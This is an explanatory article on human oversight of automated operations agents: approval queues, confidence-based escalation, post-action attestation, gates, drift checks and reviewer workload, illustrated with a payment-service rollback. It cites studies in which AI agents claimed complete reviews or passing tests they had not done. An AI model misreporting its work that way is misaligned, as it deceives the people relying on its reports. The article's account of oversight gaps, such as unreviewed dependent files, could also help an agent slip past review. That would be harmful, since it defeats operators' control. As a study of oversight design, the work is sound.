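# Human-in-the-loop designs for automated operations: approval queues, uncertainty-triggered escalation and post-action attestation

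## How automated operations work and where people can intervene

Automated operations means running servers, networks, power grids or similar systems with software that can change their state itself. Such software restarts a server that has stopped responding, steers traffic around a broken link, reroutes power after a fault, or restores the previous version of a program when a new one causes problems. People once did all of this by hand. A National Academies definition describes automation as a device or system that does, in part or in full, what a human operator used to do. What counts as automation therefore changes over time, because once a machine has taken over a function completely, people tend to see it as ordinary machine operation. Kubernetes, a common platform for running programs across many computers, constantly compares the state it finds with the state its operators asked for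 and corrects the difference. People probably already see those corrections as ordinary machine operation.

Most automation of this kind follows rules that an engineer wrote beforehand. Newer systems use agents, programs in which a large language model chooses the next step, such as searching logs, running a test or changing the live system. The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fixed pipelines, which treat every incident the same way, from agents, which decide what to look at next based on what they have found so far. A person can review a rule once, before it is switched on, but an agent makes its decisions during the incident, so anyone who is to have a say in them must be able to intervene then.

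Three designs give people a point at which to intervene in automated operations. In an approval queue, every proposed action waits until a person decides on it. Under uncertainty-triggered escalation, the software acts alone while its confidence is high and switches to recommend mode when its confidence is low. In recommend mode, it can propose actions but cannot carry them out. Escalation means handing a decision from the automation to a person, or from one person to another. Under post-action attestation, the software acts first, and a named person must record before a deadline that they have seen what it did.

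### One incident from alert to recovery

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the work with a small failure. A company deploys a new release of its payment service that keeps objects in a cache with no size limit, so memory use climbs. The service spends more and more time pausing to free memory, and payment calls slow down. The checkout service gets no answer in time and sends its calls again, which adds traffic to the already slow payment service. Eventually checkout misses its service-level objective, the company's target for speed or availability, and an alert fires.

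An incident is the period when a service violates such an objective or credibly threatens to. Suppose an agent handles this one. The survey divides the work into detection, triage, localization, diagnosis, mitigation and learning, and the agent would go through these stages roughly as follows.

The alert serves as the detection step. In triage, the agent groups the checkout and payment alerts into one incident and assigns it to the payments team. Localization is difficult because retries and queues can cause worse symptoms in an affected service than in the one with the fault. In this incident, checkout raises the most prominent alerts, though nothing is wrong with it. The agent follows traces, the records of single requests as they pass from service to service, and finds the delay in the payment service. It then has to diagnose the cause. Memory use began to rise when the new release went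 out, which suggests that the release is responsible, but a surge of customers might have much the same effect. If a few machines still run the old version, comparing their memory use with that of the others would distinguish between the two explanations.

The next step is mitigation. A restart clears the memory and lowers response times for a while, but it leaves the fault in place. The agent proposes a rollback, which removes the cause by reinstating the previous release. The proposal is sensible, but it could still do damage. The old version may be unable to read records that the new version has written, and if the diagnosis is wrong, the rollback interrupts payments without fixing the problem. An action's blast radius is how much of a system it can harm if it is wrong. Engineers often limit it with a canary, which means applying the change to a small share of the machines and watching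 what happens before going further.

After a rollback, recovery still needs to be checked, because the deployment tool's success report shows only that the old release is running. Zhao and colleagues consider recovery complete when checkout meets its objective again and the backed-up queues have returned to an acceptable state. Engineers can then use the incident to write a test that catches an unbounded cache before the next release goes out.

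### The ten levels of automation

The best-known scale for dividing decisions between people and machines comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control remote undersea vehicles and their manipulators. The scale has ten levels, from a person who gets no help to a computer that ignores the person. The table applies these levels to the rollback.

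| Level | What the computer does | In the payment incident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | An engineer finds the bad release and rolls it back by hand |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The agent lists restart, rollback, more machines, less traffic |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It offers restart or rollback |
| 4 | Recommends one option | It recommends the rollback and an engineer performs it (recommend mode) |
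| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | The rollback waits for a yes (approval queue) |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to object, then acts | The rollback runs in five minutes unless somebody stops it (veto window) |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person | The agent rolls back and notifies the engineer (acting, then informing) |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The engineer learns of the rollback by asking |
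| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it judges that it should | The engineer may never hear of it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nobody has a role |

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the engineer does not respond. If the engineer is asleep, the faulty release stays in place at level 5 and checkout stays slow, while at level 6 the rollback runs. The safer level depends on whether waiting or acting would do more harm. A veto window helps only if the person who can use it sees the notice in time.

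A single number for a whole system's level of automation was too coarse. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and let each stage have its own level. An agent may gather logs entirely by itself, do most of the analysis, and still need a person's approval before it changes anything. Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The engineer in the payment incident used to look for the fault, but with an approval queue the engineer judges the agent's diagnosis, which is not obviously easier.

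An approval queue fits level 5 of the scale. Uncertainty-triggered escalation has no fixed level because it is a rule for moving between levels, such as from level 7 for a familiar fault to level 4 for an unfamiliar one. Post-action attestation starts from level 7, where the computer must inform the person. It also requires the person to respond, which no level of the scale does.

### Which moment each design covers

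In the payment incident, the approval queue holds the proposal until an engineer has reviewed it, before any rollback runs. The proposal comes with an approval packet that contains the exact change, the evidence for it and how to undo it. The engineer can reject the proposal. The drawback is that checkout stays slow for customers while the proposal waits.

Uncertainty-triggered escalation happens a little earlier, when the agent has a diagnosis and the system decides whether the agent may act on it. If the evidence does not show whether the faulty release or a surge of customers caused the problem, the agent's confidence should fall below a set threshold and the system should pass the decision to the engineer. If the agent is highly confident in a wrong diagnosis, the system does not escalate the decision.

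With attestation, the engineer reviews the rollback after it has run. It is too late to prevent the change, but an engineer who sees that payments are now failing can reverse it before the harm spreads. The deadline is meant to ensure that someone looks soon enough to do so.

General-purpose agents are overseen in much the same way. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) name three common patterns of oversight: approval before execution, review after execution, and triggers that halt the agent and call a person when an action is irreversible, touches sensitive data or falls below a confidence threshold. Their review after execution is looser than attestation because it requires neither a named person nor a deadline. They treat autonomy as a setting that an organisation can adjust for each task and tool. The payment company, for example, could let the agent restart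 single machines and report afterwards, but require approval for every rollback.

### Built in rather than bolted on

Oversight is built into a system when the system cannot execute an action without the check. A company can adopt any of these designs without enforcing it this way. For example, it can write a policy that engineers must approve all rollbacks, repeat the policy in the agent's instructions and show pending actions on a dashboard. None of this stops an unapproved rollback if the agent holds a credential that lets it deploy software. The agent may misread its instructions, and there may be nobody watching the dashboard at three in the morning.

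Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey that covers networks as well as cloud services, call this boundary between proposal and execution the verification wall. They sort an agent's tools into those that read evidence, those that draft proposals and those that change the system. Every call to a tool that changes the system must pass a gate, which they write as a function:

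g(a, E, Π, I) → allow or deny

*a* is the proposed action, *E* the record of evidence so far, *Π* the organisation's policy, and *I* the invariants (conditions that must always hold). The gate runs outside the model, so the agent cannot get past it with a persuasive explanation. In the payment service, the agent might be able to file a rollback request but have no deployment credential. A separate service would hold the credential and refuse any request without a recorded approval for that exact change. Zhao and colleagues likewise keep credentials and unrestricted command lines away from the model, and Zhou and colleagues favour permissions that the surrounding software enforces at runtime over permissions written into a prompt.

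The idea is older than language models. Bilal and colleagues point to VeriFlow, a tool that blocks unsafe rules from a network's controller before they reach the network's devices.

The controls a company can build into the system depend on the design. In recommend mode, the system has to withdraw the agent's permission to execute, because asking the agent to hold back leaves that decision to the agent. In post-action attestation, the action has already run, so attestation cannot block it. The company can instead build in what happens when nobody responds. A system that fails closed either undoes the action or refuses to take further ones.

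A gate that nobody can bypass still has limits. Bilal and colleagues point out that even a sound gate guarantees only the properties it checks, and does not protect against stale evidence, defects in the checker or conditions that nobody modelled. Where the check is a person's approval, the gate guarantees that somebody approved the proposal, but not that they read it.

### How much authority researchers have tested

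Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems for service operations that use language models. They classed each by the strongest thing it did during its evaluation without a new human decision, and ignored what its designers said it could do in principle. Their levels run from L0 to L4:

- L0 scores or ranks data that somebody supplies.
- L1 advises, and a person carries out every step.
- L2 investigates with queries of its own choosing but changes nothing.
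- L3 carries out a bounded action that a person has explicitly approved.
- L4 carries out reversible actions of a kind that people approved in advance, within fixed limits.

Of the 22 systems, fourteen were at L1, six at L2, none at L3 and two at L4. L3 is the approval queue, so that design is hard to judge from these systems. Some come close to L3. LLexus, for instance, drafts and guides the response to an incident while a human owns every change, but it does not execute what the human approves. The audit covers only published work up to August 2026, so it would miss a product that a company runs in-house and has never described in a paper.

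The two systems at L4 are Nissist and STRATUS. Nissist carries out the steps of a troubleshooting guide that its tools support and hands the rest to the on-call engineer. Its developers tested it with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents but did not analyse rollback. STRATUS acts on its own and can undo its actions. Its designers guarantee that it will not leave the system it operates on worse off, provided that nothing else is changing that system at the same time, undoing an action restores the earlier state, and the risk of each action stays within bounds. They tested it in interactive benchmarks. There is no controlled evidence for either Nissist or STRATUS from a live service with real users.

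Bilal and colleagues reached a similar result with a different sample and looser categories. Of 13 operational systems, they classed one as a read-only copilot, seven as analysts and five as able to propose or make limited changes. Four of those five executed something, but no study tested the full sequence of proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback. None of the 28 language-model studies in their collection had a long-term study of the people involved as its main contribution.

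### The evidence grades

Zhao and colleagues use five grades to describe how far a test supports a claim. The last column of the table applies them to an agent that rolls back faulty releases.

| Grade | Kind of evidence | What it establishes | For the rollback agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | A concept or untested proposal | The design is feasible | A paper describes the agent |
| E1 | A benchmark, including faults that researchers inject | Comparative accuracy, but not behaviour in natural failures | The agent repairs memory leaks planted in a test system |
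| E2 | Replay of past production incidents | Performance on realistic cases, with the benefit of hindsight | The agent diagnoses last year's incidents from stored data |
| E3 | Deployment or a user study | People use it, but not that outcomes improved | Engineers work with the agent for six months |
| E4 | A controlled comparison in production | An effect on recovery and on harm | Comparable incidents with and without the agent, measured as they happen |

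Each grade applies only to the component that researchers tested. For example, the diagnosis assistant RCACopilot has a data collector that runs in production, but this does not raise the grade of its language-model diagnosis, which was tested only on stored incidents. Twelve of the 22 systems have E3 evidence, most of it about advice or investigation.

Scores at the lower grades can also overstate a system's ability. On OpenRCA 2.0, a benchmark of 500 failures with the causal steps labelled, agents named the correct service in 76.0 percent of cases. The figure fell to 61.5 percent when the path to the answer also had to be right, and to 20.7 percent for the complete set of root causes. An engineer who approves a rollback because the agent named the right service may be relying on a faulty explanation.

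Zhao and colleagues found only one E4 result in the wider literature they reviewed. It comes from Narya, a system without a language model that predicts failures in a cloud platform and acts early to protect the virtual machines at risk. Its developers could compare outcomes in production over fifteen months because Narya chooses from a small set of actions with measurable results. According to Zhao and colleagues, evidence gets thinner as systems are given more authority because testing real actions exposes the live service to the errors the test is meant to measure.

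The same grades can apply to human oversight, but the comparison has to vary the oversight. A year of records in which engineers approved and refused rollbacks is E3 evidence that people used the approval queue. Showing that the queue prevented harm would require comparing similar incidents handled with and without it.

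## Approval queues: checking an action before it runs

When the agent in the payment incident proposes to roll back the faulty release, its request goes through nine steps in an approval queue:

1. The agent proposes an action and names the exact command and target.
2. A set of rules classifies the action by how much harm it could do and how easily an engineer could reverse it.
3. Software assembles the approval packet.
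4. The queue routes the packet to a reviewer who knows the service and has authority over it.
5. The reviewer approves or declines.
6. Just before execution, the system checks that the conditions behind the approval still hold.
7. A separate service, which holds the credentials, carries out the action.
8. Monitoring software compares the result with what the reviewer approved and checks that the service has recovered.
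9. A log stores the request, the evidence, the decision and the result together.

The pause for a decision takes little work to build. Turan (2026) points out in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that agent frameworks supply it ready-made, but don't help a company judge whether its approval policy is good. *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, a guide from Elastic, which sells monitoring software, places the pause immediately before the first step that increases impact. An agent can search logs and open a case without permission, but approval after a rollback would only endorse something that had already happened.

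### Sorting actions by risk

If every action waited for approval, reviewers would spend much of their day on harmless ones. Turan simulated a reviewer whose reliability falls after 25 reviews. When all 125 test actions went to this reviewer, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 percent when only 64 percent of the actions were reviewed. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, so the simulation shows only that more review can in principle make a system less safe.

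The usual answer is to sort actions into tiers. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, has three:

- Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, and they run without a person. Restarting one instance (one running copy of the payment program) might belong here.
- Notify actions carry medium risk. They run, and the operators learn about them. Adding machines to the payment service is a plausible example.
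- Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible, and they wait for an explicit yes. The rollback affects every payment, so it belongs in this tier.

The boundaries between the tiers vary between sources. A second page, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, gives a stricter baseline, in which only reading is autonomous and even a low-risk change needs one reviewer. Under that baseline, the restart would also have to wait for a reviewer.

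AWS also recommends using fixed rules, not a language model, to make the final decision on an action's tier. The agent reads logs that an attacker may be able to write to. Text that misleads the agent into proposing a harmful action could also mislead a model into classifying that action as harmless. A rule that puts every production rollback in the approve tier doesn't depend on what the logs contain.

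Some designs calculate the risk of each action. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, first run the proposed action in a small replica of the system. They estimate its blast radius, B, from the services within three calls of the target, weighting each by its traffic and by the share of the simulated period in which it performed badly. They then compute a score for how safely an engineer could reverse the action:

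RC = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r)

B_max is the largest blast radius among the actions being considered in the incident, and r is a fixed reversibility score for the type of action: 0.90 for a configuration rollback and 0.10 for a restart. Actions that score at least 0.6 run automatically, and the rest go to a person.

In tests with five kinds of injected fault on a 30-pod cluster, repairs degraded 5.2 percent of previously healthy services with this gate, compared with 25.6 percent without it. The gate sent 35 percent of actions to a person. Without the gate, the worst case was a memory leak like the one in the payment service, where restarts caused problems in three other services.

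A weakness of the formula is that B can never exceed B_max, so a configuration rollback always scores at least 0.90 and runs unreviewed, no matter how many services it might disrupt. If a release rollback had the same r, no engineer would review the payment rollback, even though the old version may be unable to read the new records. That risk depends on what this particular release has written to the database, so a score for the type of action can't capture it.

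### When nobody answers

A request without a time limit can wait forever and stall the agent. AWS recommends a timeout that passes the request to a second reviewer or falls back to a safe default. AWS says this default is typically to block the operation, so the queue fails closed. Elastic tells its readers never to treat silence as approval.

Refusing the rollback also does harm, because checkout stays slow. A company could combine the three responses. If the on-call engineer hasn't answered after five minutes, the request goes to a second engineer. If nobody has answered when the request expires, the system refuses the rollback and begins restarting payment instances one at a time, a step the company approved in advance. The restarts are a stopgap while somebody phones the team.

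Default time limits in products can be far too long for an incident. According to Elastic's *Human-in-the-loop workflows*, the documentation for its automation product, a yes-or-no request fails after 24 hours and a request with a longer form after 72 hours, though in some versions the form waits indefinitely unless the company sets a limit. By default, the product also accepts only the first response when a request goes to several people, so a hasty approval can prevent a more careful reviewer from rejecting the action.

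### An approval packet for the rollback

AWS asks that a review request include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of the agent's actions so far. Elastic says the request should also state what happens if the reviewer declines or does nothing. The packet below applies this advice to the payment incident, with invented figures.

| Item | Contents |
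|---|---|
| Decision | Roll back the payment service from release 2.8.0 to 2.7.4? If you decline, 2.8.0 stays in place and checkout stays slow. |
| Command | `kubectl rollout undo deployment/payment --to-revision=41 -n prod` |
| Target | 36 production instances on 2.8.0. Four comparison instances already run 2.7.4 and stay as they are. |
| Diff | Program: 2.8.0 → 2.7.4. Memory limit per instance: 4 GB → 2 GB. |
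| Dry run | 14:19, deployment service: the cluster accepts the change. No other service changes. |
| Evidence | 13:40, deployment log: release 2.8.0 complete. 13:40–14:18, metrics: memory per instance rises from 1.1 to 3.6 GB on 2.8.0 and stays at 1.1 GB on 2.7.4. 14:05–14:18, traces: slow checkout calls spend most of their time waiting for payment. 14:12, alert: checkout misses its objective. |
| Rival diagnoses | Customer surge: traffic is up 8%, but the 2.7.4 instances carry the same load each and are healthy. Slow database: query times are unchanged. |
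| Uncertainty | 2.8.0 has written 11,200 payment records. The 2.7.4 instances have read 310 of them without errors, but none of those were refunds. |
| Blast radius | All card payments. Checkout, refunds and subscriptions depend on this service. Four instances restart at a time, for about six minutes in total. |
| Rollback plan | Stop if more than 1% of payments fail for two minutes, then redeploy 2.8.0 (revision 42). Back up the database first. Hold unfinished payments in the queue and clear the cache. |
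| Success check | Checkout meets its objective for ten minutes and the backlog of repeated calls is gone. |
| Expiry | 14:30, or as soon as anyone deploys another version. |

The revision number in the command is easy to overlook, but without it Kubernetes restores whichever version came before the current one. If a colleague deployed an attempted fix, 2.8.1, while the request was waiting, the command without the number would restore 2.8.0, the release with the leak.

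A diff lists what will change, including anything the agent's summary leaves out. Here it shows that the rollback also halves the memory limit. The evidence suggests this is harmless, since the old version uses 1.1 GB, but the reviewer should know about it. The diff covers only the deployment's own settings, so if they point to a configuration file stored elsewhere, a change in that file won't appear.

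The dry run submits the change to the cluster without applying it. It can catch a misspelled name, a missing permission or a rule that forbids the change. It doesn't start the old release, so it can't show whether that release will process payments correctly. The 310 records are better evidence on that question, but the packet lists refunds as untested. A reviewer who sees this might approve the rollback on the condition that refunds pause until somebody tests them.

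The reviewer can use the timeline to check whether the proposed cause came before its supposed effects. Memory began to rise when the release went out, half an hour before the alert. The timing alone doesn't rule out a surge of customers, so the packet also includes the four comparison instances.

The rival diagnoses are included because language models often find the right cause but rank it too low. *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2026) reports 35 cases in which the model ranked the true cause below other hypotheses, 8 in which it came across evidence for the true cause and then dropped it, and 57 in which it stopped before reaching the cause. A reviewer who sees only the top diagnosis cannot correct the ranking. Listing the rivals helps in the 35 cases but probably not in the 57, because the model never reached the true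 cause in those.

The rollback plan has to do more than replace the program with an older version. According to *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for networks of agents, it should also cover the database, caches and unfinished tasks. In the payment service, a payment may be half complete when the instance handling it restarts. If the plan ignores such payments, some customers could pay twice.

### Evidence from outside the agent

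Recent tests give good reasons not to rely on a packet written entirely by the agent, even though it would probably read well.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five file-review tasks, including a decision on whether to ship a payments service. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Although all the files fitted into each model's working memory, agents left files unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent of those runs, the final response either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

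The problem also occurs in ordinary work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of those sessions, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24 percent of the reports. In a typical example from *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), an agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log contained only text searches through the test files and no test run.

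These studies concern coding and file review, not incident response, so the rates may differ for an agent that proposes rollbacks. The same lesson still applies to the packet: its software should run the memory query itself, rather than rely on the agent's statement that memory is stable on the old version, so that the reviewer can see the measurement even when the agent has misread it or never looked.

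The independence of the evidence in the packet is a matter of degree. An agent that chooses which queries to include can leave out the one that contradicts its diagnosis, even without intending to mislead. A company can prevent this by fixing a standard set of queries for each type of action, such as a comparison of the old and new versions for every rollback. Several graphs also count as one piece of evidence if they depend on the same faulty sensor. The comparison in the packet would mean little if the monitoring system had stopped collecting data from the four old instances and was repeating their last known value.

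### Keeping an approval valid

An engineer who approves the rollback at 14:24 approves one action under the conditions at the time. Elastic lists five things that a record should tie together for an approval to work as a control:

- Evidence: the record includes the measurements that the reviewer saw.
- Action: the approval covers one command with one target and fixed parameters. A general approval to "fix payments" could authorise almost anything.
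- Identity: the record names the person who decided and the time of the decision.
- Time: the request has a deadline and fails closed afterwards.
- Outcome: the record shows what ran, what the system skipped and whether the service recovered.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry survey in which only 28 percent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments. Convenient approval methods can also make it harder to tell who approved an action. Elastic's product lets a company send approval links to a chat channel, and people can use them without signing in. The documentation warns against using those links for anything destructive or hard to reverse.

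A command often reads files that the reviewer never sees, which makes it hard to specify exactly what action is being approved. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, examined the history of 20 public software repositories. Of 542 commits (saved changes) that altered a file the deployment or policy check would read, 296 left the approved file untouched. A check on the approved file alone would have passed all 296. In one demonstration, changing one line in a separate settings file lowered the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero, and the check did not detect the change.

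Asking the agent to list the relevant files helps, but not reliably. Hossen had two coding agents record the files behind four tasks, and their records covered all the relevant files in 59 of 62 runs. Two of the three incomplete records were for a deployment with Terraform, a tool that builds cloud systems from text files, and contained none of the 42 Terraform files. Hossen proposes that the gate get the list from a source it can verify. For example, Terraform can save a plan that includes the configuration behind it, and the system can then apply exactly that plan.

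The same gap affects standing approvals, in which a reviewer approves a type of action once and later requests of that type run without further review. AWS recommends limiting each approval to a specific command, parameter pattern or resource. According to Hossen, a rule that matches only the text of a command still permits any change to the files the command depends on. In the 20 repositories, a standing approval tied to all the relevant files would have needed renewal after about one commit in ten.

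Even if every file stays the same, the running system can change between approval and execution. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a design that addresses it. In the payment incident, the design would work as follows.

Software first turns the agent's request into a contract with fixed fields: the target, the conditions that must hold before and after the action, and the way to undo it. It then computes a digest of the evidence, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The engineer signs the contract and digest together, so the signature can't be reused for another action or newer evidence. The system then issues a certificate that is valid for a limited period. A separate program, called a broker, has the permissions to carry out the action. Immediately before the rollback, the broker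 checks the signature, the certificate's time limit, the current policy and whether anyone has revoked the approval. It also runs a drift check, which compares the live system with the evidence the engineer saw.

Suppose a colleague deploys 2.8.1 at 14:25. The drift check finds that the release differs from the one in the evidence, and the broker blocks the action. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a companion paper, gives similar examples from cloud systems, such as another process changing network rules or shutting down the target machine after the approval.

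Someone has to choose the tolerances for a drift check. The payment service's memory use rises every minute, so a check that required an exact match would block every rollback. The release number should match exactly, but memory might only need to stay above the level that justified the action. If the tolerances are too loose, the broker will let the rollback run even if the system has changed in ways the engineer would have cared about.

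The Sovereign Assurance Boundary is a proposal, and He and Yu tested its prototype on a single workstation with 500 sample contracts and simulated actions. The broker's check took a median of 0.15 milliseconds, so the delay is no reason to leave it out. The system still admitted unsafe actions at a rate of 0.4 percent, and He and Yu acknowledge that an authorised source can supply false evidence and that people under pressure may sign negligent changes. Their design sends rollbacks of moderate blast radius to a panel of automated validators and reserves human signatures for riskier actions such as firewall changes.

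According to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), the re-check and the use of the approval should happen as one indivisible step. Otherwise the system could change between them, or two processes could use the same approval. Each approval is single-use, so if the broker crashes halfway through the rollback, it has to ask again, because the situation is no longer the one the engineer approved.

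After execution, the system can compare what changed with what the reviewer approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for business records. In the paper's example, a person approves marking an invoice as paid, and the database also creates a notification that nobody approved. The tool holds both changes back, finds the mismatch and cancels them. In tests across 206 tasks, it blocked every incorrect change and let every correct one through. The agent supplies neither the list of approved changes nor the list of actual ones, because it would then be checking its own work.

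A release rollback can't be cancelled as cleanly. Customers' payments reach the old version as soon as its first instances start. The system can detect a mismatch and stop before starting the next four instances, but it can't undo the payments that have already failed.

### How long requests wait

All of this takes a reviewer's time, and requests from other services compete for it. A simple model shows how quickly delays build up. If one reviewer handles requests in order, and both arrivals and review times vary randomly, the mean time from arrival to decision is:

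T = 1 / (μ − λ)

μ is the number of requests the reviewer can handle in an hour, and λ is the number that arrive. The formula is a special case of the one *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses to model human review of AI output. At 90 seconds a review, μ is 40. With 30 arrivals an hour, T is 1/10 of an hour, or 6 minutes. With 38, it is half an hour.

| Requests per hour | Reviewers | Time per review | Mean time to a decision |
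|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 90 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 38 | 1 | 90 seconds | 30 minutes |
| 38 | 1 | 30 seconds | 44 seconds |
| 38 | 2, sharing one queue | 90 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 25 | 1 | 90 seconds | 4 minutes |

Increasing the load from 30 to 38 requests an hour makes the wait five times as long, because the reviewer has almost no idle time left to catch up. At 40 requests an hour, the queue grows without limit. The packet also expires after ten minutes, to protect the company from outdated approvals. In this model, 19 percent of requests take longer than that at 30 an hour, and 72 percent do at 38, so at the higher rate the expiry would block most of the company's repairs.

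If every review took exactly 90 seconds, the half-hour average would fall to about 16 minutes. However, incidents tend to produce many requests at once, which lengthens the wait.

The table also shows why reviewers are under pressure to skim. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each packet instead of 90 cuts the average wait from half an hour to under a minute, and everyone waiting for a repair will notice. But the payment rollback packet takes longer than 30 seconds just to read. Reviewers also tire of approving mostly harmless actions (approval fatigue), but the pressure to skim would exist even without this fatigue.

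Bartolucci and Vivo reach the same conclusion from a model of a rational reviewer, who checks an item only if its apparent risk of error exceeds a threshold:

π* = θ / (κK)

K is the loss from an error that gets through, κ is how effectively review finds errors, and θ is the loss to the rest of the queue from using the reviewer's time. Congestion raises θ, which raises the threshold, the probability of error above which an item is reviewed. In the numerical example, an increase in risky items made the queue more congested and raised the threshold from about 11 to 33 percent, so an item with a 25 percent chance of being wrong would no longer be reviewed.

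This is theory, but *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites related evidence from patent offices. Examiners whose promotions left them with less time per application searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

Skimming may not even save time. Suppose that careful reviews catch every bad action, while 30-second reviews miss two bad actions in every hundred requests, and each takes the same engineer an hour to repair. A skimmed request then takes an average of 0.5 + 0.02 × 60 = 1.7 minutes, compared with 1.5 minutes for a careful review. At 38 requests an hour, skimming creates about 65 minutes of work every hour, so the queue never clears.

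There are better ways to shorten the wait. Adding a second reviewer cuts it to about two minutes without making reviews less careful. Moving 13 of the 38 hourly requests from the approve tier to the notify tier cuts it to four minutes, provided that those 13 are low-risk. An automated reviewer could also decide some requests, but it would make errors of its own. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting each reviewer's load and pausing low-priority agents when requests exceed that limit. It also recommends planting known-bad requests in the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch, since a fast queue looks the same on a dashboard whether its reviewers are efficient or have stopped reading.

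## Uncertainty thresholds: when automation should stop acting and only recommend

Tiers specify in advance which types of action need a reviewer, so an obvious rollback and a doubtful one join the same queue. Uncertainty-triggered escalation instead depends on how sure the agent is in each incident. It requires a threshold and an estimate of the probability that the proposed action is right. The threshold can be derived with a few lines of algebra, but a trustworthy probability estimate is much harder to get.

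### The reject rule

The uncertainty threshold comes from pattern recognition. A program that reads handwritten postcodes, for example, can pass an unclear one to a clerk instead of guessing. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when this is worth doing. The 2021 survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* describes Chow's rule as accepting the certain penalty of a rejection to avoid a possible error.

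In automated operations, suppose that a wrong action costs W and asking a person costs D. D includes the engineer's time and the harm that continues while the incident waits. The proposed action is right with probability p. If the agent acts, the expected cost is (1 − p)W. If it asks, and the person always decides correctly, the cost is D. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)W < D, which rearranges to:

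p > 1 − D/W

The costs in these two examples are invented. Wrongly restarting a container (a packaged copy of a program) costs $2,000 and asking costs $200, so the threshold is 0.90. A database failover moves the main database's work to a standby copy. A wrong failover can lose recent payments, so W is $100,000. Asking costs $2,000, so the threshold is 0.98. If each action has a 0.95 probability of being right, the agent should restart the container, because the expected loss of $100 is less than the $200 cost of asking. It should ask about the failover, because the expected loss of $5,000 is more than the $2,000 cost of asking.

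*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold for language-model agents and proves that, if the probabilities are accurate, it is the only threshold that minimises expected cost.

The cost of asking can also vary between incidents, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule that allows for this. If the only engineer on call is asleep and the database is already down, asking about the failover might cost 10,000, which lowers the threshold to 0.90.

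### When the reviewer makes mistakes

An engineer who reviews a bad failover may approve it. If reviewers miss a share m of the errors, asking costs D + (1 − p)mW, because the missed errors still do their damage. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)W is less than that sum, so the rule becomes:

p > 1 − D / ((1 − m)W)

| | Container restart | Database failover |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong action (W) | 2,000 | 100,000 |
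| Cost of asking (D) | 200 | 2,000 |
| Threshold if reviewers catch every error | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Threshold if they miss half | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Threshold if they miss 86 percent | 0.29 | 0.86 |

A controlled experiment on people who review automated actions measured a miss rate of about 86 percent. With such a reviewer, the agent would restart containers without review even when it is probably wrong, because a review that catches one error in seven is rarely worth 200.

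The lower threshold doesn't make the actions safer. At a probability of 0.90, an unreviewed failover has an expected cost of 10,000, compared with 10,600 if the weak reviewer is asked and 2,000 if a perfect one is. Skipping the weak review saves only 600, so the company would gain far more from improving reviews.

The formula assumes that the person can only accept or reject the proposal, but in recommend mode an engineer can also choose a different action. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) models this kind of handover, though from a small language model to a larger one. If the helper is right with probability q whatever the agent proposed, the agent should hand over when its own probability of success is below q − D/W. For an engineer who handles 90 percent of failover incidents correctly, that threshold is 0.88.

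Both models leave out reviewers who reject good actions. If they refuse a share f of the good ones, and each refusal costs R, the agent should act when:

p > ((1 − m)W − D) / ((1 − m)W + fR)

Suppose a reviewer catches every bad failover but also refuses one in ten good ones, and each wrong refusal causes 50,000 in extra downtime. The threshold then falls from 0.98 to 0.93.

The miss rate isn't fixed either. It probably rises when the system asks too often and when a mistaken proposal comes with a convincing packet. The agent also has a third option, which is to run one more query that might settle the diagnosis. Shaikh includes this option by comparing the value of what the agent may learn from another step with the resources that step uses.

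### Where the confidence number comes from

A system can estimate the probability that an action is right in four ways:

- Model probabilities: a language model assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word it writes, and software combines these into a score. Many commercial models don't expose them.
- Stated confidence: the agent writes down a number, such as 85 out of 100.
- Agreement: the system runs the same diagnosis several times and counts how often the runs reach the same answer.
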